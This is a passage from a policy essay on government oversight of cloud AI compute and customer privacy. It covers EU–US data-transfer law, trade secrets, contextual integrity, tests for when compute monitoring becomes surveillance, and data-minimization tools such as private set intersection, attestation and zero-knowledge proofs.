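Section 702 has caused the largest conflict. In 2020, in a case brought by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, the EU's top court struck down the main agreement for sending personal data to American companies. It found that US surveillance went beyond what was strictly necessary and that Europeans had no adequate way to challenge it. President Biden then issued Executive Order 14086, which limited intelligence collection and created a body to hear foreigners' complaints. The EU approved a new arrangement in 2023. A French politician challenged it, lost in the EU's General Court in September 2025, and appealed.

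Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* describes the order's restrictions as self-imposed by the president. A later president could therefore weaken them without asking Congress, and European companies' ability to use American clouds depends partly on no president doing so.

### Trade secrets and personal privacy

The complaints body created by Order 14086 hears cases about individuals' personal information, so it is open to Pellworth's founder but not to the company. The GDPR likewise protects her name and phone number in AWS's files, but not the number of chips her company rented.

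Companies rely mainly on trade-secret law to protect their information. In the United States, a trade secret is information that has economic value because others do not know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. The dates and size of an unannounced training run could qualify. The founder's home address is also private, but it is not a trade secret unless keeping it secret gives it economic value.

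Privacy law can stop a government from collecting information, while trade-secret law mostly limits what officials do with information once they have it. A federal employee who leaks a company's secrets can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. Agencies can also refuse to release confidential business information requested under the Freedom of Information Act. Neither protection would stop the Commerce Department from requiring a training report.

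The law also treats the harm differently. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret could be property, and that the government might owe compensation if it disclosed data after promising confidentiality. Money can make up for much of a company's loss, which is mostly commercial, but it is a poor remedy for a dissident whose name and login records have reached the police in their home country.

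The provider would submit a training report, even though the secrets in it belong to the customer. Before releasing confidential business information, a federal agency usually has to notify whoever submitted it and consider their objections. The notice would go to AWS, and Pellworth might not hear that someone had asked for its data unless the rule or the contract required AWS to pass the notice on. AWS might also object less strongly than Pellworth would, particularly if AWS was developing a competing product.

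Executive Order 14086 separately forbids intelligence agencies to collect foreign companies' trade secrets to give American companies a competitive advantage, but lets them collect the same information to protect national security. For a leading AI model, the two purposes can be hard to tell apart. The size of a Chinese developer's next training run would interest both the Pentagon and OpenAI, for different reasons, and the developer would have no practical way of finding out who had seen it.

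## Where oversight of compute becomes surveillance of customers

Even if a court finds that the Commerce Department may demand a customer's records, the demand can still be surveillance. Most arguments about where surveillance begins rely on one of four tests: whether anyone reads the customer's content, whether a rule covers everyone or only the largest users, whether the data may be used for a second purpose, and whether a record can be traced to an identifiable person. These tests often give different results for the same customer.

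### Privacy as appropriate flow

An influential theory of privacy helps explain why monitoring compute differs from monitoring customers. Nissenbaum (2004) argued in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* that people who gather or share information should follow the norms of the setting it comes from. For example, a doctor may discuss a patient's illness with a specialist but not with the patient's employer.

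Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes each flow of information by five features: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind it is, and the terms on which it passes, such as consent or a warrant. On this theory, sharing information does not in itself reduce anyone's privacy. For example, Nissenbaum sees no loss of privacy when tenants give landlords the financial details that landlords expect.

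AWS sends a bill under contract to Pellworth, the fictional Dublin company that rents 512 chips. If AWS also sends the bill to the Commerce Department, the information is the same, but it now goes to a foreign government because the law requires it. Nissenbaum would treat this change as a reason to look closer. She would ask who gains and who loses, which political values are at stake, and whether the new flow of information undermines the purpose of the original setting. For example, patients who fear leaks may lie to their doctors, which is bad for everyone's health. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition predicted that invasive checks on hosting customers would similarly encourage some of them to give false information. Those customers' files would then be less useful to investigators.

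The theory's main weakness is that two careful people can apply it to the same facts and disagree. Diamantis (2025), in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, explains that an analyst must first find an older setting that resembles the new technology, as scholars once compared search engines to public libraries. A cloud provider resembles both a bank, which reports large cash transactions, and a landlord, who checks a tenant's finances but does not watch what the tenant does inside. Diamantis expects that in court this freedom to choose the comparison would favor well-funded companies over individuals. In a dispute over Pellworth's records, the government and AWS could both afford better lawyers than Pellworth.

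The theory is still useful as a checklist. Each of the four tests covers only part of what Nissenbaum asks about, and none covers who receives the data.

### Reading the content

Heim and colleagues put most weight on content, since they want providers to oversee customers without reading their code or data. This test is easy to apply because whether someone opened the files is a yes-or-no question.

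The strongest objection is that other data can reveal as much as content. Nissenbaum, Strandburg and colleagues recall that after Edward Snowden's leaks, President Obama defended the government's collection of phone records by saying that "nobody is listening to your calls". But *Evaluating the privacy properties of telephone metadata*, a study based on crowdsourced phone records, found that it was trivial to work out whose records they were. Landau (2020), in *Categorizing Uses of Communications Metadata*, writes that such records are sometimes more valuable than the content. In another article, Landau argues that the distinction between content and other data has disappeared in internet communications.

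Data about AI chips reveals less about individuals than phone records do, however. A call to an oncologist followed by a call to a relative suggests something about one person's life, while the power draw of 512 chips suggests only that a company is training a model. Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) warn in *Countering Privacy Nihilism* against concluding that the type of data no longer matters because AI can supposedly infer "everything from everything". They argue that many such inferences rely on data that is irrelevant to the thing inferred or represents it poorly.

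The surveillance objection is strong against the access log in the 2024 proposal. It is also strong against telemetry that could expose trade secrets, such as the timing of a new model. It is weak as a claim that power readings threaten individuals. The content test would permit access logs, telemetry and power readings equally, so it is a poor guide to risks beyond exposure of the customer's files.

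### Covering everyone

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition objected to the 2024 identity checks largely because they covered so many people. It told Commerce not to "require everyone in effect to get a license to use the Internet". On this view, a check becomes surveillance when it applies to people nobody has a reason to investigate.

For AI, the amount of computing a customer uses can be the reason to scrutinize them. A customer with 30,000 chips could be secretly training a leading model, but a student who rents a single H100 could not, because that chip would need about 8,000 years to perform 10^26 operations.

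The number of people a rule covers doesn't measure how closely officials look at each of them. A wiretap on one person is surveillance, while a national census usually isn't, although it covers everybody. A government could station inspectors at 20 AI companies, have them read every employee's messages, and still pass a test based on how few people are covered. It could also lower the threshold later.

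### Using the data for something else

A census would become threatening if officials used people's answers against them. Nissenbaum gives the hypothetical example of the Census Bureau sharing raw data with the immigration service.

American officials were reusing data in the 1980s, when "database matching" let them compare a list of welfare recipients with the federal payroll to find people committing fraud. Neither list revealed the fraud by itself. The practice alarmed Congress, which passed a law on matching in 1988. Nissenbaum now thinks the theory may need a sixth feature, the use of the data, partly because a company can get around limits on sharing by buying the company that holds the records. An AI developer could do the same by buying a cloud provider that serves its competitors.

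A strict ban on using customer data for a second purpose would rule out the least intrusive way to oversee compute, which is to find large training runs from the chip-hours providers already count for billing. Governments would have to collect new data instead. A loose ban would achieve little, since a rule can name a purpose as broad as "national security", which covers hacking, AI training and competition with China.

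Solove (2024) argues in *Data Is What Data Does* that legal protections should be proportionate to the harm and risk of collecting, using or transferring data. By that standard, a provider could search its billing records for a run of 10^26 operations, because this would not harm most customers. An official who used an access log to vet Pellworth's founder for a visa would need a much stronger justification.

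### Leading back to a person

Data protection law mainly protects information about identifiable people, such as a student's home address, rather than information about companies, such as the number of chips that OpenAI rents.

Nobody can be sure in advance which records will identify someone. According to *openPDS*, a paper on protecting metadata, four approximate places and times could be enough to pick out a person in location records covering millions of people. *Ten simple rules for responsible big data research* warns that even data on battery use, which seems harmless today, may turn out to identify people.

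Suppose AWS deleted the names from Pellworth's access log but kept the times and IP addresses. If one administrator connects from the Dublin office each morning and from the same house most evenings, anyone who knows her routine could tell which entries are hers. At a company of 20 people, even a record about "the customer" may describe one person's work.

### Four customers

A different measure seems most relevant to each customer. A student in Lagos who rents one chip for ten hours would face the identity check proposed in 2024. Pellworth's provider adds up its chip-hours to see whether Pellworth is near a training threshold. The training report proposed in 2024 would cover a foreign developer of a leading model.

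The fourth customer, an online retailer with a Chinese parent, rents 2,000 H100s in Malaysia. It relies on the 2026 export rule's exemption for recommender systems, and a cautious data center operator watches the retailer's telemetry for signs of other work.

| Customer and measure | Does anyone read content? | Does it cover everyone? | Could the data serve a second purpose? | Does it identify a person? |
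|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student: identity check and access log | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pellworth: chip-hours from its bills | No | No | Yes | Hardly |
| Leading developer: training report | No | No | Yes | Yes, a few people |
| Retailer: ownership check and telemetry | No | Partly | Yes | Hardly |

None of the measures in the table requires inspecting customers' content, but all of them reuse data collected for another purpose. Asking whether a measure does either of these things therefore doesn't help much in choosing among them.

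The case for calling a measure surveillance is strongest for the student, because three of the tests support it. The student's ten-hour rental would cost $30 at $3 an hour, less than the estimated $39 for the identity check. The government would also learn nothing useful about advanced AI from the check.

In Pellworth's case, only the purpose test counts the metering as surveillance, and the test seems too strict here because the company is far below the threshold. But Pellworth would also have faced the 2024 identity check, which would have put it in nearly the same position as the student, with its founders' names and its administrator's log-ins on file.

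The tests are evenly split on whether the training report amounts to surveillance of the developer. The report covers very few companies and doesn't involve inspecting their files, but it includes the owner's name, card number and log-in times. Those details identify people and reveal almost nothing about the model. Without them, the report would mostly contain facts about a company, and the main question would be what officials could do with those facts afterward.

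The retailer is the hardest case. Its 2,000 chips are well above the export threshold of about 760, so its size gives the operator a reason to look. But the rule applies because of where the parent company is, and the questions about ownership may also reach much smaller customers. A French-owned retailer with the same chips and software would not have to prove an exemption. None of the four tests covers whether it is fair to single out a customer for its ownership.

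If the data center's operator read the retailer's data to check the exemption, that would be surveillance under all four tests. The operator would be reading content about every shopper, suspected or not, and could link it to their accounts. It would also be using shopping records to enforce export controls.

### Inspecting an industry

Governance researchers are mainly concerned with AI developers. Heim and colleagues want to limit oversight to customers whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. They argue that a government cannot simply rely on AI companies' own reports, since the companies have growing incentives to obscure their results. On this view, a giant training run is an industrial activity, and a government may inspect it as it would a chemical plant.

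Heim and colleagues compare cloud providers to airlines, banks and phone companies, which already have to check identities or keep records for governments. These comparisons would justify broader checks than the researchers propose, because an airline checks every passenger, however cheap the ticket. Chemical plant inspections are a better comparison because inspectors learn about the plant's processes without needing its workers' home addresses, and they don't inspect everyone who owns household chemicals such as bleach.

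### Identity checks for ordinary users

Infrastructure firms are mainly concerned for law-abiding customers. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition told the US Department of Commerce in 2024 that these customers have good reasons to withhold their names and addresses. They may want to avoid unwanted messages or identity theft, or "may simply not like being watched". The coalition also pointed out that criminals could easily avoid identity checks on rented servers by buying a used laptop and connecting to open Wi-Fi.

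This is persuasive for cheap servers and much less so for the developer of a leading model, which can hardly expect to stay anonymous.

Civil-liberties groups seem to have said little about compute rules specifically. Their campaigns in 2026 concerned what the government does with data that companies already hold, including surveillance under Section 702 and purchases from data brokers. These concerns are more about how data is reused than how many customers a rule covers, so they would apply to a developer's training report as well as a student's identity file.

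### What a threshold misses

Security advocates are mostly concerned about China. A visiting fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues in *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) that advances in civilian technology feed directly into military technology, and that every day of continued Chinese access to American computing is a risk. If that is right, a Chinese company's rental of computing power can matter even if the company never trains a leading model.

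*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) gives two examples from before the export rule. INF Tech, a startup in Shanghai, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a data center in Indonesia. Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. If INF Tech's chips were also B200s and ran at 40 percent utilization, they would need about 18 months to perform 10^26 operations, while Tencent's would need about three months. A rule that covered only training runs of that size might therefore never apply to INF Tech, even though the company had about seven times the computing power that the export rule now allows without a license.

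Tan also warns that developers could split training runs and hide behind shell companies. Compute thresholds can miss these developers, but identity checks on small customers can miss them too.

Tan suggests strict checks on companies on the Entity List and their affiliates, with audits of other customers only when they exceed a compute threshold. For ordinary users, this is fairly close to what the infrastructure firms wanted. Restricting only the chips that are too powerful to export would be one way to spare businesses that use the cloud for streaming or storage.

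Some arguments for letting Chinese companies keep their cloud access are arguments for surveillance. Tan notes that American agencies might use foreign intelligence law to learn about Chinese developers' progress from the cloud companies that serve them. Keeping access could therefore expose those customers to more surveillance than a ban would.

### Whether purposes expand

Opponents of monitoring often argue that governments find new uses for a system once it exists, and the American plans seem to fit this pattern. In 2021 the aim was to trace hackers. When Commerce published its proposal in January 2024, Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said the government could not have "non-state actors or China or folks who we don't want" training models on American clouds, according to ITPro's *US proposes new ‘know-your-customer’ restrictions on cloud providers*. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming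 for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) also introduced the proposal as a way to find out which foreigners were training powerful models.

By November 2026, the deciding factor was where a customer's parent company had its headquarters. According to Morrison Foerster, the broader aim of the export controls is to limit Chinese companies' ability to build advanced AI "for military and civilian purposes", which has little to do with stopping hackers.

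Customer checks can also outlast the rule that introduced them. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) explains that the government never enforced the 2025 diffusion framework but applied many of its KYC requirements in individual deals. Even Heim and colleagues, who want narrow oversight, suggest using the same records to investigate unreported training runs, study national trends in computing and measure AI's environmental impact.

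But the shift from hackers to AI training to foreign ownership does not show that officials reused one database. The presidential orders of 2021 and 2023 relied on emergency powers, while the 2026 rule relies on export law. Commerce never finished the 2024 rule, so providers never had to build the identity files that officials might later have searched for Chinese owners. The government also abandoned plans including the training report and the diffusion framework. The 2026 rule has broader aims than the 2024 proposal but requires far less information about individuals. A government worried about Chinese access to chips would probably have written such a rule even if nobody had proposed identity checks for hackers.

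The 2024 proposal itself provides better evidence, because its training report also includes card numbers and access logs suited to tracing hackers.

If the 2024 rule had taken effect, customer data would also have been easy to reuse for other purposes. American providers would now have files on the beneficial owners of their foreign customers, collected to help catch hackers. A provider that also ran data centers abroad would need to know which customers had Chinese parent companies, and those files would be an obvious place to look.

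## What data minimization can preserve

Officials cannot reuse a file that a provider never made or has already deleted. Article 5 of the EU's GDPR turns this idea into a duty called data minimization. *Principles of Data Protection*, guidance from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, explains that an organization should process personal data only if its purpose "could not reasonably be fulfilled by other means", and should store the data for as short a time as possible. Article 5 also limits reuse. Under its wording, reproduced in *Data Protection Principles* by Malta's regulator, the IDPC, an organization must collect data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not later process it in a way that conflicts with them.

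Although the GDPR protects only people, data minimization works the same way for a company's secrets. A regulator names its purpose, lists the facts that the purpose requires, and drops the rest. It then asks how precise each remaining fact has to be and who has to hold it.

### The training report, line by line

Suppose the Commerce Department wants to know which foreign developers are training very large models, roughly how large the models are, and when they might appear. It also wants some assurance that nobody will steal the models. The table applies the procedure to each item in the training report that the department proposed in 2024.

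| Item in the 2024 report | What Commerce would receive | What happens to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's names | Legal name | Provider keeps trading names |
| Beneficial owners | Parent company and its country | Provider keeps individuals' names until a justified request |
| Addresses | Country of the main office | Provider keeps the street address |
| Place the training request came from | Country | Provider keeps the details |
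| Card, account and transaction numbers | Nothing | Provider keeps them for billing |
| Email and telephone | Nothing; Commerce writes through the provider | Provider keeps them |
| IP addresses and times of access | Nothing | Provider keeps them briefly for security |
| Estimated operations | A range, such as 1 to 3 × 10^26 | Provider keeps the chip-hours |
| Start and completion dates | The quarter in which training should end | Provider keeps the dates |
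| Training practices and chip model | Nothing | Chip model stays on the invoice |
| Policies for protecting the weights | Whether the developer certifies that it meets a named standard | Developer keeps the policies |
| Security breaches in the past four years | Nothing from the provider | Developer answers Commerce directly |

A report would then fit on one line: a Canadian company with no foreign parent, between 1 and 3 × 10^26 operations, finishing in the third quarter of 2027, certified to the standard. This is close to the minimum Executive Order 14110 required.

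Some of these choices are debatable. Knowing the quarter in which training will start is enough for a government that wants warning of a new model, but a government that wants to inspect the developer before training begins needs the date. If one person controls the developer, that person's name may matter more than the parent company's. The provider could check the name against the public sanctions lists and tell Commerce only if it found a match.

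Leaving out the email address and telephone number matters because intelligence agencies use them to designate surveillance targets. The drawback is that Commerce would have to contact the developer through the provider, which is slower and a little awkward.

Commerce could still get the other facts by asking follow-up questions, which the proposal already allowed and which the provider had 15 days to answer. A minimized version would keep that power but require each request to name one customer, state a reason and list the items sought. Commerce would wait up to 15 days for details in the few cases where it needed them, and would not hold them in the others. The proposal also gave providers 15 days to file a new report after discovering an inaccuracy, and they would have to do so less often because a one-line report contains fewer facts.

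If Commerce only wanted to track trends, it would not need customers' names. A provider could report that 14 customers in a region had passed 10^25 operations that year, and leave out any region with fewer than five such customers so that nobody could guess who they were.

### Techniques for learning less

Removing questions from a form is the simplest kind of data minimization. Other techniques let a provider or government check a fact without seeing the records behind it.

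| Technique | What it hides | From whom | Main cost | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks only above a threshold | Small customers' details | Provider and government | Misses small but dangerous users | Ready |
| Verifying, then deleting | Identity documents | Thieves and later investigators | Nobody can re-examine them | Ready |
| Digital credentials | Everything but the fact proved | Provider | Needs an issuer that knows the fact | Arriving for people, early for companies |
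| Certification with penalties | The records behind a claim | Provider and government | Depends on honesty | Ready |
| Private set intersection | Customers who are not shared | Other providers | Providers must agree on whom to list and how | Fast software, apparently unused for this purpose |
| Attestation | Code, data and weights | Provider and government | 10 to 13 percent in one training test | Works on single machines, unproven for large runs |
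| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Code, data and weights | Provider and government | Minutes of proving per step for tiny models | Research |

A threshold protects the most people for the least effort. A provider that examines only the 200 largest of its 100,000 accounts doesn't have to create identity files for the rest, so nobody can steal or demand those files. The provider can also monitor some of the 200 less closely than others. Heim and colleagues suggest that occasional spot checks may be enough for less risky activities, and that continuous monitoring could be reserved for riskier ones.

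Deleting identity records helps protect the customers whom a provider does check. The 2024 proposal would have required providers to keep these records for at least two years after an account closed. A provider that verified 10,000 customers a year and kept their passport scans on that schedule would have at least 20,000 scans after two years, and a thief who broke in could take them all. If the provider deleted each scan after 30 days, which leaves time for an appeal, the thief would find about 800.

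A provider that keeps no trace of past checks cannot tell when someone has used the same passport to verify 50 accounts. It could solve this by scrambling each passport number with a secret key and keeping only the result. The same passport always produces the same scrambled value, but a thief without the key cannot turn that value back into a number. If investigators discover a forger's work two years later, the provider still has nothing to compare with it, and no technique solves that problem.

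### Proving one fact

A provider that needs to know only a customer's nationality does not need the name, photograph and date of birth that a passport also shows. Digital credentials can let the customer prove nationality without revealing the rest. EU law requires every member country to offer a digital identity wallet, an app that holds such credentials, by the end of 2026.

In the simpler kind of credential, the issuer, such as a passport office, attaches a long random number to each fact about Pellworth's founder. It runs each pair through a hash function, which turns any input into a short fingerprint that nobody can reverse, and signs the list of fingerprints. When AWS asks for her nationality, her wallet sends the signed list, the word "Irish" and the random number that belongs to it. AWS computes the fingerprint and finds it on the list. It cannot guess the other facts because it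 does not have their random numbers.

AWS does see the signed list, though, and if the founder shows the same list to Google, the two companies can compare records and recognize her. The issuer can reduce this risk by giving her many copies with different random numbers, each to be used once. Anonymous credentials avoid the problem because the wallet never shows the issuer's signature. Each time, the wallet produces a new mathematical proof that it holds a valid signature on the fact in question, and two such proofs share nothing that would link them.

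Companies could use the same technology. Ireland's company register could issue a credential to Pellworth, which could then prove that it was incorporated in Ireland without revealing its directors. The European Commission proposed a digital wallet for businesses in November 2025.

Country of incorporation is a weak test. Megaspeed, the Singapore company that reportedly supplied Nvidia chips to Alibaba through its subsidiary, could have truthfully proved that it was based in Singapore. The 2026 export rule depends on where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. Company registers often don't record that, so the credentials they issue can't reliably prove it. If somebody later buys the company, the provider may also keep relying on an outdated credential unless the register cancels it and the provider checks again.

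Anonymity also leaves investigators without a customer's name after a crime. Designers can address this by having the wallet attach an encrypted copy of the name that only a court or another third party can decrypt. But anyone who steals that party's key can decrypt every customer's name.

These credentials would add little privacy under a rule aimed at AI. A developer that spends $200 million on chips signs a contract, so the seller already knows who it is. The customers who would benefit most from anonymity rent a server for $5 a month, and a rule with a sensible threshold would exempt them anyway. The credentials are therefore mainly worth using if a government requires identity checks on small accounts to catch hackers.

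### Certifications and penalties

A customer can also certify a claim and accept a penalty if it is false. Pellworth might certify that it has no Chinese parent company, that it will train one model using fewer than 10^24 operations, and that it will report any change. The provider then needs corporate records only if it has reason to doubt these claims.

The 2024 proposal contained much of the law this would need. It prohibited false statements to Commerce made "directly or indirectly through any other person", which could plausibly cover a customer's false certificate that a provider passed on. It treated each statement as continuing until the person who made it notified Commerce of a change, so a company that was sold and didn't report it would be in violation. The proposal also cited a general criminal law that punishes lying to the federal government with up to five years in prison.

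Penalties deter only people who expect to be caught and have something to lose. If a customer would gain $10 million from a false certificate and has a one in ten chance of being caught, only a penalty of more than $100 million would make the lie unprofitable on average. On a $20 million rental, the proposal's highest civil fine would have been $40 million. Prison is a stronger deterrent, but not for a director in a country that won't extradite to the United States.

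Certificates are more useful when the provider can compare them with information it already has. It can easily check Pellworth's promise to stay below 10^24 operations against the company's bill, but not Pellworth's statement about its owners. Heim and colleagues compare the approach to selective tax audits, in which the authority accepts most returns but can demand evidence for any of them.

### Matching customers between two providers

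Providers could exchange customer lists to catch a developer that splits a training run among them, but the lists are valuable commercial secrets. Private set intersection (PSI) lets two providers learn which customers they share without revealing the rest of their lists to each other.

Suppose providers A and B agree to list every customer that has used more than 7 million H100 chip-hours in the past year, about a tenth of the compute for a 10^26-operation run. Three fictional developers are on the lists. A has Tessel and Orrin, and B has Tessel and Vantry. Both providers use the same public formula to turn each customer's company registration number into a smaller number. Tessel becomes 4, Orrin 9 and Vantry 6.

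Each provider also picks a secret number, say 3 for A and 7 for B. A raises its customers' numbers to the power of 3, divides by 23 and keeps the remainders. Tessel's number is 4, and 4^3 is 64, which leaves a remainder of 18. B does the same with the power of 7, so its result for Tessel is 8. They exchange results, and each repeats the calculation on the other's results with its own secret power. B returns A's numbers in their original order, so that A knows which customer each belongs to.

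| Customer | Starting number | After its own provider's secret power | After both secret powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tessel, from A's list | 4 | 18 | 6 |
| Orrin, from A's list | 9 | 16 | 18 |
| Tessel, from B's list | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Vantry, from B's list | 6 | 3 | 4 |

The two entries for Tessel end up as the same number because the order of the powers does not matter: (4^3)^7 and (4^7)^3 are both 4^21. A sees a 6 on both lists and knows that B also serves Tessel. A also sees B's 4 but cannot tell that this number stands for Vantry, because A does not know B's secret power. With numbers this small, A could find the secret in a minute by trying every possibility. Real systems use numbers so large that no known method could find it in a useful time.

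A match alone does not show that Tessel has crossed the threshold. More elaborate versions let one provider attach a value to each entry, which the other can read only if the entry matches. If A attaches 40 million chip-hours to Tessel's entry and B has counted 35 million, B can add the two and see that the total, 75 million, exceeds the roughly 70 million needed for 10^26 operations.

Matching customer lists privately takes negligible computation. Ling, Tang and colleagues (2026) report in *Multi-Party Private Set Intersection from Intersection-Gated Oblivious Pseudorandom Function* that the fastest two-party methods match lists of millions of entries in less than a second. Their own method, for three or more parties, matched ten lists of about a million entries each in eight or nine seconds on a laptop with a simulated fast network, and in 29 to 71 seconds with a slower one. These times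 exclude some preparation and are for a version that protects against parties who break the protocol. Lists of very large cloud customers would have perhaps a few hundred entries.

Designing the comparison is harder than computing it. Ling and colleagues' method finds entries that are on every party's list, so if ten providers used it together, it would miss a developer that had divided its run among three of them. The providers could instead compare lists in pairs, which takes 45 comparisons for ten providers. But if each of the three supplied a third of the threshold, any two of them would see only two thirds of it. The pairs would have to flag developers at a lower total, or somebody would have to combine their results.

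Heim and colleagues think thresholds already discourage developers from splitting a training run across providers. They argue that a new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computing as the last, so a developer trying to stay below a threshold set just above today's models would need more than ten providers. This is reassuring about the largest runs, but a developer could split a run that barely exceeds the threshold between just two providers.

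Matching also requires the providers to use the same identifier for the same customer. If Tessel rents from B through a subsidiary with its own registration number, the entries will not match, so someone must trace the ownership first.

A provider could also cheat by listing every AI company it can think of, customer or not, to learn which ones rent from its competitor. The software can limit the length of each list but cannot check whether the entries are genuine, so an auditor would have to compare the lists with real invoices. Even if the lists are honest, competitors learn something about each other's business from the matches, and Heim and colleagues warn that this could raise antitrust problems. Sending the results to a regulator or an independent body would be safer.

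Ling and colleagues' guarantee fails if the designated sender and receiver secretly cooperate. For a different use, they suggest giving these roles to an industry coordinator and a national authority with separate management and legal duties. Cloud providers could do the same. The 2024 proposal already encouraged providers to join a consortium that would use privacy-preserving tools to share data against hackers. The consortium would have helped smaller providers with the tools and could have tested the tools first in an environment run by industry or the government.

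### Attesting to a training run

Bills show how many chip-hours a customer used but not how the customer divided them among models. The customer could show this with attestation, a signed statement that confidential-computing hardware produces about the software it is running. The hardware could record which training program ran and for how long, and take a fingerprint of the finished weights. A regulator could check the signature without seeing the program, the data or the weights.

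In 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* described a related use, which is comparing fingerprints at each stage to show that a developer trained, tested and released the same model. It judged the technology close to ready but still one to four years away, and left open whether existing AI chips could be made secure enough or developers would need new ones.

Confidential computing now slows some uses much less than it did. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that it reduced inference throughput on a single H100 by 17.7 percent for one language model and 21.1 percent for another. On the newer B200, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured a loss of 1 to 3 percent for inference with well-configured software and 30 to 40 percent with poor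 settings. The loss for training on eight chips was 10 to 13 percent.

The whole training penalty came from encrypting the data that the chips exchange, while the calculations ran at almost full speed. This suggests a larger penalty for large runs, which also have to exchange data between machines. Asad and Grunseid tested only one machine, did not measure how long attestation takes, and wrote the paper for Confidential.ai, a company that presumably has an interest in the technology. If their percentages held for a $229 million run of 10^26 operations, the protection would cost roughly $23 million to $30 million. Pellworth would pay at least $110,000 extra for its four weeks. A developer might accept that cost to protect its weights from theft, but it probably wouldn't do so just to satisfy a regulator that could read the total compute from the bill.

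In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) discuss taking measurements inside the chips or with devices attached to them, which could also work for developers that own their data centers. They expect such methods to remain vulnerable to cheating until researchers make substantial progress.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In principle, a developer could prove that it had trained a particular model with fewer than 10^26 operations, and a regulator could check the proof without trusting the developer, the provider or the chip's manufacturer.

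In practice, nobody can do this for a large model. The prover has to translate every calculation into a form the verifier can check, and training contains an enormous number of calculations. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) adds that training is harder to prove than inference because it runs for a long time, it often involves randomness, and each step depends on the last.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a 2024 system, takes 882 seconds to prove one training step for an image-recognition network with 10 million weights. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps one after another would take 2.8 years, and leading language models are thousands of times larger than this network.

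Proofs are faster when developers adjust an existing model by training only a small set of additional weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports proving times of about 17 or 31 seconds per step, depending on how many weights the developer adds, and less than 0.2 seconds to check the final proof. A run of 10,000 steps would still take about two to four days to prove.

In Liang and colleagues' method, the developer first locks in its finished weights with a cryptographic commitment, so that it cannot change them later. An auditor then chooses some test texts, and the developer proves what score the model gets on them. By timing the main parts of the calculation separately and adding up the results, they estimate that proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with just over a billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The proof does not cover how the developer trained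 the model or how much computing that took.

For some purposes, a score could be more informative than the amount of computing. An auditor could choose texts about building weapons and find out how well the model predicts them, without obtaining a copy of the model. But the developer would also have to show that the model it committed is the one it releases.

A proof about size is much easier when it concerns the bills instead of the training. Suppose three providers have billed a developer for 25, 20 and 15 million chip-hours. Each gives the regulator a signed cryptographic commitment, which fixes its figure while hiding it. With a common type of commitment, anyone can combine the three into a commitment to the total without seeing the figures, and the developer can prove that the total is below 70 million. The regulator learns neither the exact total nor each provider's share. The proof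 involves one sum and one comparison, so an ordinary computer could produce it in well under a second.

Nobody seems to have tried this with cloud bills. It would fail if the developer left out a fourth provider, so the regulator would need either the matching procedure or a duty on every provider to submit commitments for its large customers. Like any total from bills, it also gives only an upper limit on the compute used for training. A developer that used 90 million chip-hours, mostly to run a chatbot, could not use this method to show that most of them did not go to training.

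### Limits on keeping and using data

Some data will remain even after minimization, and institutions have to limit what happens to it. The 2024 proposal set a minimum retention period but no maximum. A better rule would set both for each kind of record. Ninety days of access records is probably enough to investigate most stolen accounts. Records of a training run's size may be worth keeping for years, since they reveal little about any individual.

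The longest retention periods should apply to the largest customers. Heim and colleagues want records to help trace the origin of an AI system that causes harm, and the harm might occur years after training. That is a good reason to keep a leading developer's file for five years, but it hardly applies to a student who rented one chip for ten hours.

A ban on reuse works better if it lists what officials may do than if it prohibits "incompatible" purposes, because lawyers can argue at length about compatibility. The rule might let Commerce use training reports only to assess the risks of large models, and bar it from sharing them for visa decisions or for tax or immigration enforcement. The Data Protection Commission notes that the GDPR treats statistical use as compatible with the original purpose, subject to safeguards, and a similar exception for published totals would be reasonable here.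 Legislators can repeal a ban and officials may ignore it in an emergency, so it is more dependable when the reports contain little worth reusing.

The 2024 proposal would have required providers to protect identity records, by encryption or other methods, from unauthorized outsiders and from staff who did not need them. It would not have required these limits when providers shared threat information with each other or with a consortium. Such sharing can stop an attack, but "threat information" could include a good deal about customers who turn out to be innocent, so providers should attach a deletion date to it.

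Commerce could also have requested an audit of a provider's identity program, but the training-report section contained no matching check on Commerce. An independent auditor could test whether providers delete what they are supposed to and whether officials open only the records they need. To make the test of officials possible, Commerce's system would have to log who opened each record, when, and for what stated reason. The log will deter misuse only if someone outside the department reads it. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve enforcement actions, and the same requirement could apply to requests for the names and addresses that providers hold back.

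Customers should normally find out when a provider has reported them, which the training-report section did not require. A judge could allow a delay if notice would spoil an investigation. But most reports would concern companies that had done nothing wrong, and notice would let them correct mistakes. For example, if a provider overestimated the compute used in a training run by a factor of two because it assumed the wrong number format, the developer is most likely to notice.

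### What minimization cannot do

Investigators often don't know which records they need until later. When the United States put Megaspeed on its Entity List in November 2026, the most useful evidence about its customers would have been old connection logs and payment records from the data center in Johor. An operator that deleted its logs after 90 days would have had only the last three months of them. Once a government becomes suspicious, it can order a company to preserve its records, but the order can't recover records already deleted.

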